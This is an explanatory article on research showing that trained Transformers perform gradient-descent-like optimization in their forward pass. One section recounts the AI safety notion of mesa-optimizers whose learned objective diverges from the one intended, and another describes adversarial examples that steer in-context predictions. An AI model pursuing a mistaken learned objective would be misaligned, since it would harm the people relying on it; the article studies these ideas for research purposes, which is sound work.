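# The ETH Zurich and Google research on mesa-optimization in Transformers

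## In-context learning, attention and the idea of a learned optimizer

In-context learning is the ability of a neural network to improve its predictions by using examples in its input, while its weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed. Large language models have this ability although their developers do not program it in. Starting in December 2022, researchers at ETH Zurich and Google developed one explanation. They trained small Transformers, the neural network design behind most language models, on artificial prediction problems. They argued that the trained networks run an optimization algorithm as they process their input, fitting a small model to the examples there and then using that model to predict. The group called this mesa-optimization, a term from AI safety, where it refers to a possible danger.

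The argument rests on two papers. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) trained models directly on regression, the task of predicting numbers from other numbers. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained models only to predict the next item in a sequence, which is closer to how language models learn.

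Johannes von Oswald, first author of both papers, was a doctoral student at ETH's Institute of Theoretical Computer Science from 2018 to 2023, supervised by Angelika Steger and João Sacramento. Von Oswald's CV also lists two stays at Google, in Zurich in autumn 2022 under Alexander Mordvintsev and in Seattle in summer 2023 under Max Vladymyrov, both co-authors of the first paper. After defending a thesis on the same theme, *Interpretability of Learning Algorithms Encoded in Deep Neural Networks* (2024), von Oswald joined Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, where Sacramento also works. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a co-author of the second paper, founded that team to do basic research in AI, according to Google Research's page *Blaise Aguera y Arcas*.

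### The puzzle

The term "in-context learning" became common with GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that Brown, Mann and colleagues presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They typically put 10 to 100 worked examples of a task into the model's input, added one unsolved case, and let the model continue the text. Performance rose with the number of examples, even though the model's weights did not change. In a simple case, the input pairs "maison" with "house" and "chat" with "cat" and ends with "chien", and the model continues with "dog".

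In ordinary machine learning, a model learns by changing its weights. During in-context learning, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes in a forward pass (one run from input to output). This may not be learning at all. A model trained on a large part of the internet has already seen French and English word pairs, so the examples may only indicate which familiar task is wanted. Brown and colleagues deliberately chose terms that leave open whether the model is learning a new task or recognizing an old one. Settling the question requires tasks the model cannot have seen and a measure of how well anyone could learn them from the examples given, and linear regression provides both.

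### Regression, squared error and one gradient step

In linear regression there are $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is a list of input numbers and $y_i$ the output that belongs to it. The model is $y = Wx$, with $W$ a matrix of parameters, and the aim is to find a $W$ that fits the pairs. The usual measure of misfit is the squared error, which von Oswald and colleagues write as

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wx_i - y_i\rVert^2 .$$

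Gradient descent lowers this error by moving $W$ a little in the direction in which the error falls fastest. One step changes $W$ by

$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i - y_i)\,x_i^{\top},$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Each pair contributes one term, its current error multiplied by its input.

The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) fit $y = 2x$. If gradient descent starts from $W = 0$ with $\eta = 0.2$, the errors are −2 and −4, and the sum of each error times its input is −2·1 − 4·2 = −10. Averaging over the two pairs and multiplying by $-\eta$ gives a step of +1. Further steps take $W$ from 1 to 1.5 and then 1.75, approaching 2. For linear regression, ordinary least squares gives the best-fitting $W$ directly with a formula, and a variant called ridge regression adds a penalty on large parameters. All three procedures can produce similar predictions from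 the same examples, so it is hard to tell from a network's predictions alone which one it is using.

### Training a network to learn

To get a Transformer to do regression in context, researchers train it on a great many small regression problems, each with its own hidden $W$. In the basic set-up of the first paper, von Oswald and colleagues draw a random $W$ for every problem, generate ten input-output pairs from it, and add an eleventh input without its output. Inputs have ten components and outputs one. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to make the squared error on that last output small on average over problems $\tau$:

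$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\big\lVert \hat{y}_{\theta}(D_\tau, x_{\tau,\text{test}}) - y_{\tau,\text{test}}\big\rVert^2\Big],$$

where $D_\tau$ stands for the ten pairs. Every training step uses fresh problems, so the network never meets the same one twice. Storing any particular $W$ in the weights is then useless. What does help, on every problem, is a procedure that leads from ten examples to a prediction. In the words of *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023), a theoretical treatment of the same set-up, this is a method for "learning a learning algorithm".

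In-context learning is a form of meta-learning, which has two loops. The outer loop is ordinary training, which slowly changes the weights over many problems. The inner loop runs within a single forward pass and changes only activations. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) point out in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* that older meta-learning methods specified the inner procedure explicitly and left only some of its settings, such as the step size, to the outer loop. In a Transformer, nobody specifies the inner algorithm, and it may even differ in kind from the outer one. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of compositionality in neural networks, notes that it can have a different learning rate, a different update rule and different built-in biases.

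Researchers knew that such training succeeds before the Zurich group's first paper. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a 12-layer Transformer with 9.5 million parameters on linear functions of 20 inputs. Least squares, the best possible method here, recovers such a function exactly from 20 examples. The Transformer's normalized error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Memorization cannot explain this, because the model was trained on 32 million random functions and the closest of them would still have given an error of about 0.2. When Garg and colleagues cut the training set to 10,000 functions, the closest match would have given an error of about 0.5, yet the model's error stayed about as low as before. At least in this artificial setting, the network has learned a general method for fitting linear functions, though Garg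 and colleagues did not establish which one.

### Attention, and attention without the softmax

Any answer to that has to look at what a Transformer computes. Its input is a sequence of tokens, each of which the network holds as a vector $e_j$. In language the tokens are words or pieces of words; in the regression experiments a token can hold an input, an output or both. The part of the network that moves information between tokens is the attention layer. It multiplies each token by three trained matrices to produce three further vectors: a query $q_j = W_Q e_j$, a key $k_j = W_K e_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V e_j$. To update token $j$, the layer compares its query with the key of every available token by a dot product, turns the resulting scores into weights, and adds up the values in proportion to those weights. With a further trained matrix $P$, the update is

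$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_i \frac{\exp(k_i^{\top}q_j)}{\sum_l \exp(k_l^{\top}q_j)}\,v_i .$$

The fraction is the softmax, which makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the Transformer, also divides each score by the square root of the key's dimension. A layer usually contains several such units, called heads, each with its own matrices, and adds their results. Full Transformers alternate attention layers with small feed-forward networks that process each token separately.

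Linear self-attention omits the softmax and uses the raw scores as weights:

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_i (k_i^{\top}q_j)\,v_i .$$

Without the softmax, the attention weights can be negative and need not sum to one. The layer then consists only of sums of products, so one can work out by hand what it does. Von Oswald and colleagues present this as their only departure from the standard attention layer. It is a considerable one, because softmax attention is still more common in practice, and a result about linear attention needs further argument before it applies to softmax attention.

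The linear form has an older history. Because there is no softmax in the way, one can regroup the sum:

$$\sum_i (k_i^{\top}q_j)\,v_i = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)q_j .$$

The expression in brackets is a matrix that acts on the query exactly as a layer of weights would. Each new token adds one product $v_i k_i^{\top}$ to it. In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) showed that, apart from normalization, this is a design Jürgen Schmidhuber had published in the early 1990s. In that design, a "slow" network with ordinary trained weights continually rewrites the "fast" weights of a second network in response to the input. Others had noticed parts of this connection earlier; *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits Ba and colleagues (2016) with the equivalence for unnormalized attention.

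A Transformer's trained matrices are fixed, but a linear attention layer also has a second set of weights, implicit in its activations, that depends on the input and changes with every token. Storing associations in these weights does not by itself amount to learning from errors. The layer only adds new associations to the weights, and Schlag and colleagues pointed out that the associations begin to interfere with one another once they outnumber the dimensions of the keys. They proposed a different layer, designed to correct errors, which looks up the value these weights currently return for a key and then writes in a correction. The first Zurich paper keeps the additive layer and shows that it can perform a gradient step if its trained matrices have suitable values, because the gradient is also a sum of products, with one term per example.

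### Three claims of different strength

Akyürek and colleagues, at Google, MIT and Stanford, worked on the same hypothesis at the same time, and their paper appeared a month before the first one from Zurich. They proved that a Transformer can take a gradient descent step on a single example using a constant number of layers, and that it can update a ridge regression solution to include one more example. Their construction uses several full Transformer layers in sequence, including the feed-forward parts.

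Akyürek and colleagues then compared trained models with the textbook methods. On problems without noise, a 16-layer model agreed closely with ordinary least squares. When they added noise, it followed the ridge regression that is optimal for that noise level. The best-matching method also depended on depth. One-layer models came closest to a single gradient step, though not very close; models with two to four layers resembled ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. The researchers also trained small networks, called probes, to read intermediate quantities from the activations. The probes could recover a vector that summarizes how inputs and outputs vary together around layer 7, and the fitted parameters around layer 12. Akyürek and colleagues called this evidence preliminary. Nonlinear probes worked better than linear ones, whereas their own construction stores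 the quantities linearly.

Garg and colleagues had shown that trained Transformers perform about as well as least squares. Akyürek and colleagues had shown that Transformers can in principle run known algorithms and that trained ones behave like them. Neither result shows that training arrives at any particular construction, an objection that von Oswald and colleagues raise against Akyürek's work. They go further, claiming that their construction needs only one linear attention layer and that the weights found by training match it. This claim is easier to refute because it can be checked by looking at the weights.

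### Optimizers that training produces

The word "mesa-optimization" comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a theoretical paper written with support from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*, "below" as against "above". The paper's glossary defines the terms as follows:

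- An optimizer is any system that "internally searches through some space" of candidates (outputs, policies, plans or strategies, for example) and picks out those that score well on "some internally-represented objective function".
- A base optimizer is "an optimizer that searches through algorithms according to some objective". In practice it is the training procedure, usually a form of gradient descent, and its objective is the base objective.
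- A mesa-optimizer is "a learned algorithm that is itself an optimizer".
- A mesa-objective is "the objective of a mesa-optimizer".

The definition of an optimizer has two requirements, both about a system's internal workings: it must perform a search, and its objective must be, in the words of the paper's introduction, "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything. The optimizer is the person who designed it. Good performance alone is therefore not evidence of optimization, so the accuracy that Garg and colleagues measured could not have settled whether their model was a mesa-optimizer.

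Hubinger and colleagues saw a danger because programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever training produced that scored well. An agent trained in mazes where every door is red might learn to seek red things instead of doors, and would then competently pursue the wrong target once the doors were blue. A system might also turn out to be a powerful optimizer when nobody intended it, although they added that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers.

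The 2019 paper counts learning algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible parameters for those that do well on an objective. This is relevant to the Zurich work because, if a forward pass really contains gradient descent on a squared error, there is a reason to call the network a mesa-optimizer. The paper also describes meta-learning research, in which networks appeared to acquire their own learning procedures, as the existing work that came closest to producing mesa-optimizers.

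The Zurich group uses "mesa-optimizer" more loosely than the 2019 definition. In the second paper, von Oswald and colleagues call the mechanism they find a mesa-optimizer "to emphasize that it is acquired through training", and their mesa-objective is the squared prediction error over the sequence so far. That usage does not mention search, and finding a fixed series of gradient steps in a model does not settle whether the model meets the 2019 definition.

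## How an attention layer can carry out gradient descent

Gradient descent normally changes a model's weights and leaves the data alone. A Transformer can't do that during a forward pass, because only its tokens change from layer to layer. Von Oswald and colleagues get round this in the first paper with a small piece of algebra. If a gradient step changes $W$ by $\Delta W$, the squared error afterwards is

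$$L(W+\Delta W)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert (W+\Delta W)x_i-y_i\rVert^2=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wx_i-(y_i-\Delta W x_i)\rVert^2 .$$

The right-hand side contains the old $W$ and new targets. Subtracting $\Delta W x_i$ from every target therefore has the same effect on the error as adding $\Delta W$ to the weights, so a network that changes the targets never has to store the new weights.

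For the same pairs, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and a starting weight of 0, doubling the learning rate to 0.4 makes the gradient step +2. The weight becomes 2, and the model predicts 6 for a query input of 3. In the other version, the weight stays at 0 and twice each input is subtracted from its target, which changes the targets from 2 and 4 to 0 and 0. The new targets are the errors that remain to be fitted, so no error remains in this example.

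### The four matrices

The paper's Proposition 1 gives values for the trained matrices with which one linear attention layer makes this change to the targets. Each token holds an input and its target together, $e_j=(x_j,y_j)$. In block form, with $W_0$ for the starting weights and $I$ for identity matrices, the values are

$$W_K=W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}I_x&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\W_0&-I_y\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\frac{\eta}{N}I .$$

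The key and query matrices delete the target and keep the input, so the score between two tokens is the dot product of their inputs. The value matrix computes $W_0x_i-y_i$, the error of the starting model on example $i$, and puts it where the target was. The projection multiplies by the learning rate and divides by the number of examples. The input half of each token stays as it was, and the target half changes by a sum of errors, each multiplied by its score:

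$$y_j\;\leftarrow\;y_j+\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i^{\top}x_j)\,(W_0x_i-y_i)\;=\;y_j-\Delta W x_j .$$

In the example, the query enters as the token (3, 0). Its scores with the two context tokens are 1×3 = 3 and 2×3 = 6, and their values are −2 and −4. The layer adds 0.2 × (−2×3 − 4×6) = −6 to the empty target slot. Reversing the sign gives 6, the same prediction as before.

Ordinary training sets the starting weights $W_0$ and the learning rate, which are stored in the trained matrices and so are the same for every task. Only $\Delta W$ depends on the examples in the input. A second layer of the same kind takes a second gradient step, because the targets it receives are the errors that remain after the first.

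Gradient descent suits attention because it needs only products and sums. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) points out that solving least squares directly also needs a division, or an inversion for matrices, which gradient descent approximates by repeated multiplication and addition.

### What training finds

Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training produces this construction. They trained a single linear attention layer on the regression problems described earlier, with ten examples of ten-dimensional inputs, and compared it with a layer set by hand to the values above. They chose the hand-set layer's only free number, the learning rate, by searching for the value that gave the lowest error over 10,000 tasks.

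On 10,000 validation tasks, the two layers had the same loss and made nearly the same predictions. The researchers also compared the layers' sensitivities, meaning how much each prediction changes when the query input changes. For a linear prediction, the sensitivity is the fitted $W$, so this comparison tests whether both layers fit the same model to the examples. The two sensitivities pointed in almost exactly the same direction.

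Two different algorithms could still produce the same $W$, so the paper also compares the weights. Only the products $PW_V$ and $W_K^{\top}W_Q$ affect the output, and scaling one up and the other down by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. After correcting for this difference in scale, von Oswald and colleagues averaged the trained matrices with the constructed ones, and the averaged network had the same loss as the two original networks. An average of two networks that work differently would normally perform badly. The match is also visible in plots of the matrices.

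The trained layer also matched gradient descent on inputs outside its training range of −1 to 1. On larger inputs, the errors of both rose steeply, since gradient descent's learning rate was now too big for the steeper error surface. Both diverged when applied repeatedly, but improved steadily for 50 steps when the researchers damped each step by a factor of 0.75. The shared failures are better evidence of a match than shared success on the training distribution, where any good method would do well. The match broke down when the network cycled through a very small fixed set of tasks, such as 128, but was almost perfect with several thousand.

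*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proves that, in this one-layer case, training loss is lowest when the layer takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent, in which a matrix rescales the gradient differently in different directions. If the inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, the matrix reduces to a single learning rate, $n/(n+d+1)$ for $n$ examples of dimension $d$, and the solution is the Zurich construction. The best rate is smaller when there are fewer examples. In ten dimensions, it is 10/21, or about 0.48, with ten examples and close to 1 with a thousand. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* shows that training from a suitable starting point reaches this optimum.

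The proof strengthens the finding but also makes it less surprising, because a single linear attention layer can compute only a narrow class of functions, and none of them performs better than a step of gradient descent. Deeper networks can compute a wider range of functions.

### Why deeper networks beat gradient descent

When von Oswald and colleagues stacked several linear attention layers, the trained networks did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. The researchers could account for the gap with a variant they call GD++. In the basic construction a layer changes the targets and leaves the inputs alone. In GD++ it also changes the inputs,

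$$x_j\leftarrow (I-\gamma XX^{\top})\,x_j ,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the example inputs and $\gamma$ is one more number for training to choose. A single attention head can make both changes at once.

The change to the inputs helps by making the steepness of the error surface more even across directions. The eigenvalues of $XX^{\top}$ give the steepness in each direction. If one direction is much steeper than another, a step small enough for the steep one makes hardly any progress along the shallow one. The change turns each eigenvalue $\lambda$ into $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$. With $\gamma=0.1$, eigenvalues of 1 and 5 become 0.81 and 1.25, so the ratio between them falls from 5 to about 1.5. At the best fixed step size, plain gradient descent may leave two thirds of the error in $W$ after each step when the ratio is 5, but only about a fifth when it is 1.5. If $\gamma$ is so large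 that an eigenvalue equals $1/\gamma$, that eigenvalue becomes zero and the information in its direction is lost.

The fit became almost perfect again when the comparison was with GD++, both for a network that applied one layer twice and for a network of five layers with separate weights. The averaging test also worked for the network that reused one layer.

In a post titled *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, Blaine, who runs the group AI Safety Tokyo, objects that moving from gradient descent to GD++ gave the researchers free parameters to adjust until the results fitted. They did introduce GD++ because plain gradient descent did not fit, and the five-layer version has ten adjustable numbers, a learning rate and a $\gamma$ for each layer. But they trained these numbers to solve regression tasks, in the same set-up as the Transformer, not to match the Transformer's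 answers. They also read $\gamma$ directly from the weights of trained two-layer networks, and for 25 examples per task it was 0.099. A parameter invented to rescue a theory would be unlikely to have this value, because a separate calculation of how evenly GD++ spreads the eigenvalues shows the benefit peaking near 0.099 and collapsing just above 0.1.

Blaine also found it odd that GD++ appears with two layers but not with one. Under the update rule, a layer computes its new targets from the inputs it receives, so changing those inputs can help only the next layer, which a one-layer network doesn't have.

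Ahn and colleagues also found some theoretical support for GD++. For inputs with equal variance in all directions, it corresponds to a critical point of a multi-layer linear Transformer's training loss, where the loss is locally flat. This is weaker than their one-layer result, because a critical point need not be the best solution. In their three-layer experiments, though, the loss at such points was close to zero.

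### Where the match weakens

Deep networks with separate weights in each layer still behave like GD++ on data like their training data, but their weights provide weaker evidence that they implement it. Averaging their weights with those of the construction raised the loss for most random seeds, possibly because scale can shift between layers in more ways than the simple correction allows for. Their behaviour also diverged from GD++ far from the training range.

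With the softmax restored, a single head could not match one gradient step, however the researchers tuned its training. For a small attention score $s$, the exponential is roughly $1+s$, so softmax attention adds an unwanted constant to every weight. Subtracting one head's output from another's can cancel this constant. In trained two-head layers, von Oswald and colleagues found that the unwanted parts of the two heads' matrices were almost exact opposites, and that the sum of the matrices was close to the construction. Two heads performed much better than one but still fell short of gradient descent. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026), a later theoretical paper, similarly reports that multi-head softmax attention trained from random weights comes to approximate a "debiased" gradient descent predictor. LayerNorm, the step that rescales each token in a standard Transformer, also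 lowered both accuracy and agreement with gradient descent, probably because it discards information about the size of inputs and targets.

Linear attention alone can fit only linear models, so the researchers put a small feed-forward network in front of it and trained the two together on sine waves of varying height and phase, with ten points from each. The feed-forward network learned to turn the inputs into useful features, and the attention layer then fitted a linear model to those features. The resulting curves closely resembled those of a control network whose last layer the researchers adjusted with one explicit gradient step.

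The other restriction is that each token already contains both an input and its target, which arrive separately in ordinary sequences. When von Oswald and colleagues presented them as alternating tokens, a two-layer network learned to match one gradient step, though training took about ten times as long. They could not get the two-layer network to work without softmax in the first layer. Shortly before its error dropped, the first layer's output for each token came to depend strongly on the next token. The researchers take this as a sign that the first layer copies targets into input tokens and the second performs the gradient step. This division of labour appears again, as token binding, in their work on next-token prediction.

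### Newton's method as a rival

The most direct challenge concerns larger, standard Transformers. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a 12-layer GPT-2-type model with softmax attention on 20-dimensional inputs and up to 40 examples. They fitted a separate read-out to every layer to track how the prediction improved from layer to layer, and estimated how many steps of a known algorithm would give a similar prediction.

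Their main candidate was Iterative Newton, which approaches the inverse of the matrix $S=X^{\top}X$ through the rule

$$M_{k+1}=2M_k-M_kSM_k .$$

If $S$ is just the number 5 and the first guess at its inverse is 0.1, the rule gives 0.15, then 0.1875, then 0.199, approaching the exact inverse of 0.2. Each step squares the relative error, which goes from 0.5 to 0.25, 0.06 and 0.004. Gradient descent with a fixed step size multiplies its error by some fraction at each step, so it needs far more steps to reach high accuracy.

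Between layers 3 and 9, each layer of the Transformer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match this progress grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers were equivalent to hundreds of steps. Fu and colleagues then made the problem harder by introducing a hundredfold difference in steepness between directions and changing the orientation for every task, so that no fixed rescaling stored in the weights could help. The Transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to match it.

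This rules out plain gradient descent with one step per layer for that model, but it doesn't show that the model uses Newton's method. Fu and colleagues claim only that the model approximates some second-order method, meaning one that uses the curvature of the error surface as well as its slope. BFGS, another second-order method, fitted about as well. Their proof that a Transformer can run Iterative Newton uses one layer per iteration plus eight layers of overhead. That would leave a 12-layer model with only four iterations, so the trained model must be using its layers more efficiently than the construction in the proof.

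GD++ may be closer to Newton's method than its name suggests. Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, proved that with suitable settings it converges as fast as Newton's method. Each layer computes its correction from inputs that the previous layer has already corrected, so the corrections compound. The expression $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$ is a cubic in $\lambda$, and applying it twice gives a polynomial of degree nine, while each step of plain gradient descent raises the degree by only one. At least for linear attention, then, the dispute between "gradient descent" and "Newton" is partly about labels. The theorem doesn't show whether GPT-2-style models use GD++ in particular.

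Vladymyrov and colleagues, who include von Oswald, also found that trained linear Transformers outperformed GD++ when the amount of noise differed between tasks. The networks' weights contained a term resembling momentum, which carries part of earlier steps forward, and another that shrank predictions when the data looked noisy. Akyürek and colleagues had already found that which algorithm best matched a trained Transformer varied with its depth and the noise in the data. The algorithm a Transformer learns seems to depend on both the task and the architecture.

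### Attacks that do not transfer

In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) compared algorithms by their weaknesses. One gradient step is easy to manipulate because its prediction is a plain sum over the examples. In the example above, replacing the pair (1, 2) with (1, −8) changes the prediction from 6 to 0.2 × (−8×3 + 4×6) = 0. An attacker can get any other answer the same way. If two models run the same algorithm, an attack designed for one should steer the other to the same wrong answer.

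Attacks derived from the one-step formula worked almost perfectly on trained one-layer linear Transformers, which further supports the original finding. On GPT-2-style models, they disrupted the predictions but did not move them to the attacker's chosen value. Attacks also transferred poorly between these models and least squares. They transferred well between small Transformers trained from different random seeds, but less well as the models grew, so two large networks with the same design, training and accuracy may have learned different procedures.

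Anwar and colleagues tested one gradient step and least squares, but not the many steps of GD++ that the first paper proposed for deep networks. They also say that failed transfer is indirect evidence, because it could come from different algorithms or from different implementations of the same algorithm.

### Softmax as a different kind of gradient step

*Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) argues that softmax changes which gradient step the layer takes, whereas the first paper treats softmax mostly as an obstacle. In the 2025 paper's classification task, the network sees 100 labelled points from five classes and must label another. For input vectors of length one, the exponential of a dot product is, up to a constant factor, a Gaussian function of the distance between two points. A softmax layer can therefore take a step of kernel gradient descent, which is gradient descent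 on a model built from such functions. Dividing by the softmax denominator sets a learning rate that depends on the context and gets smaller when many examples lie near the query.

Trained one-layer softmax networks mostly matched this account. They did better than linear attention on the harder versions of the task, mainly because training could set the width of the Gaussian, which determines how near an example must be to count. Some networks instead learned to attend to the most distant examples and rule out their labels.

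It is debatable whether any of these one-layer results should be called gradient descent. A single step from zero weights produces a sum of the example targets, each weighted by how similar its input is to the query. Statisticians have used such sums since the 1960s, under the name kernel smoothing, without treating them as gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge the equivalence in an appendix, but reply that smoothing describes only a single layer and that in a deeper network each layer works on the errors left by earlier layers. The case for an optimizer inside the network therefore rests on the multi-layer models. Their weights clearly match the construction when the layers share weights, but only for some seeds when they don't.

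## Optimization learned from next-token prediction

The regression experiments trained the network only to answer a single query in each sequence. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald and colleagues trained Transformers to predict each next item in a sequence, as developers do with language models, and then looked inside them for a similar mechanism.

The sequences come from a simulated dynamical system. Its state $s_t$, a list of ten numbers, changes at each step by the rule

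$$s_{t+1}=W^{*}s_t+\varepsilon_t ,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. The transition matrix $W^{*}$ is orthogonal, so it rotates or reflects the state without changing its length, and the sequence neither dies out nor explodes. Each sequence has its own random $W^{*}$ and usually runs for 50 steps. At every step the network predicts the next state, and training lowers the squared error of all these predictions together. As in the regression experiments, memorizing one matrix would not help, so the network has to estimate $W^{*}$ from the states it has seen. In a control experiment with one fixed matrix, the researchers found no mesa-optimization.

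The usual estimate comes from least squares, with each state as an input and the state after it as the target:

$$L_t(W)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\lVert s_{i+1}-Ws_i\rVert^2 .$$

Von Oswald and colleagues propose that the trained network sets up this problem during its forward pass, solves it at least approximately, and applies the resulting $W$ to the current state. Under this hypothesis, $L_t$ is the mesa-objective.

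### The proposed mechanism

Each token starts with a single state, so the first layer has to copy the previous state into it, much as with the alternating tokens in the first paper. Token $t$ then holds both $s_t$ and $s_{t-1}$. This step, called token binding, turns the sequence into a training set.

Taking one gradient step per layer, as in the first paper, works less well here because of causal masking, the rule that each position may use only itself and earlier positions (otherwise it could read off the answer). With masking, each layer uses less data to correct the early targets than the late ones. Von Oswald and colleagues cite a proof by Ding and colleagues (2023) that the resulting procedure does not reach the least-squares solution, even with unlimited layers.

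Their alternative starts from the formula for ridge regression, which gives the prediction

$$\hat{s}_{t+1}=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} s_{i+1}s_i^{\top}\Big)\,A_t^{-1}s_t,\qquad A_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} s_is_i^{\top}+\frac{1}{\lambda}I ,$$

where $1/\lambda$ sets the penalty on large parameters. The sum in brackets is what one gradient step from zero weights produces. If earlier layers have already replaced $s_t$ by $A_t^{-1}s_t$, a single gradient step gives the ridge regression answer.

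Suppose the state is one number that flips its sign at every step, and the network has seen 1, −1, 1. The two pairs are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Their products add up to −2, so a gradient step with a learning rate of 1 gives a prediction of −2 for the next state, twice the correct value of −1. Dividing the current state by the sum of the squared inputs, which is also 2, before taking the step gives the correct prediction if we ignore the penalty.

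Linear attention cannot invert a matrix, so Proposition 2 of the October 2024 version uses an iterative approximation. A simple form of it, which the 2023 version spells out, starts from $z_0=s_t$ and repeats

$$z_{k+1}=s_t+(I-A_t)\,z_k .$$

If $A_t$ is the number 0.5 and the state is 1, the rule gives 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching the exact answer of 2. It converges only if $A_t$ is scaled suitably. Multiplying by $A_t$ means adding up past states weighted by dot products, which a linear attention layer can do, so each layer can carry out one iteration. For the 2024 comparisons, the researchers used Chebyshev iteration, a faster variant with different coefficients at each step. The idea grew out of GD++, which takes a gradient step in every layer. Here, the middle layers only prepare the inputs, and the last layer takes the gradient step.

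### Evidence from the weights

The evidence is strongest for the smallest model, a single linear attention layer with two heads. The researchers bound the tokens into pairs in advance, so the layer only had to learn the gradient step. After training, its weights closely matched the construction, apart from a learned starting guess for $W$. In one run, removing every term that has no role in gradient descent raised the loss from 0.892 to 0.901, while removing the gradient terms raised it to 1.73. The layer's error also fell and then rose as sequences got longer, as it does for one explicit gradient step, probably because the sum in the gradient grows with every new pair while the learning rate stays fixed.

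This close match depended on the orthogonal matrices. When the researchers used matrices that shrink the state, the trained layer did far better than a plain gradient step. Its weights still contained a gradient term, but other terms were about as large. Repeating the current state is a good guess when a system is settling down, and the layer may have partly learned to do this.

A deeper model with six linear layers also had very regular weights. Most of the blocks in its matrices were close to multiples of the identity matrix, so the researchers could replace each block with one number. That left 16 parameters per head in each layer instead of 3,200, and averaging the compressed network with the original hardly changed the loss. The compression makes the network much easier to describe but does not identify the algorithm. Von Oswald and colleagues called the resulting formula "convoluted"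 and found it hard to interpret as mesa-optimization.

### Evidence from activations and predictions

The researchers therefore trained linear probes on each layer's activations to predict either the next state $s_{t+1}$ or the preconditioned input $A_t^{-1}s_t$. In the six-layer linear model, the probes predicted both more accurately with each layer and with longer sequences. The researchers concluded that the network combines the two strategies, reducing the error step by step while also preconditioning.

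They then trained a more standard Transformer, with seven softmax layers, position information and tokens that each held one raw state. After the first layer, each token depended mostly on its own state and the one before. Attention maps showed the same pattern, so the evidence for token binding is fairly direct. The later layers were harder to interpret because the model also learns how to encode its inputs, which obscures the structure of the weights. Probes recovered the preconditioned input gradually over the early layers and the next state abruptly at the last layer, in the order that Proposition 2 predicts.

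Any network that predicts well must end up with something close to $s_{t+1}$ in its last layer, whatever its method. The preconditioned input is a more specific quantity, so recovering it is better evidence. But a probe shows only that the activations contain a quantity in linear form, not that later layers use it. Newton's method, the rival explanation for regression models, also uses an approximate inverse of this kind. The researchers also tuned $\lambda$ by hand to get the best fit, which made the probe somewhat more likely to succeed.

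The 2024 version also compares the seven-layer model with seven steps of the proposed algorithm (six of preconditioning and one of gradient descent). Their errors fell in very similar ways as the sequence got longer. The researchers had set the algorithm's parameters for the best performance rather than the closest match to the model, which makes the comparison fairer. But two good predictors will have similar error curves because noise limits how accurate either can be. Matching weights are stronger evidence because they determine what a network computes on every input, including those where two good methods would disagree.

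Another experiment compared softmax attention with linear attention. For each layer of a trained softmax model, the researchers trained a linear attention layer to reproduce its output, then swapped it in. In a two-layer model with 20-dimensional states, the replacement's weights had much the same structure as the original's. Softmax layers might be expected to behave linearly on this task because softmax attention naturally predicts from similar past cases, and there are hardly any when the data has many dimensions and the sequences are short. The result is therefore little evidence of how softmax layers behave on data where close matches are common, such as text.

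The 2024 version extends the work to two harder systems. In one, the network receives five numbers that depend on a hidden state of fifteen, so a single observation is not enough to predict the next. The first layer combined several past observations in each token, and larger models retained more of them. In the other, the dynamics are nonlinear, and the network includes feed-forward layers that could turn the states into suitable features. Probes and error curves gave similar results in both cases. Neither experiment showed as close a match between weights as the single linear layer did.

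### Regression examples in a sequence

If the seven-layer model learns from neighbouring pairs, it should be able to do regression without further training. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this with sequences of the form $x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2,\dots$, where $y_i=W^{*}x_i$ and every $x_i$ is a new random input. The model's error fell as examples accumulated, although it had not been trained on such a task.

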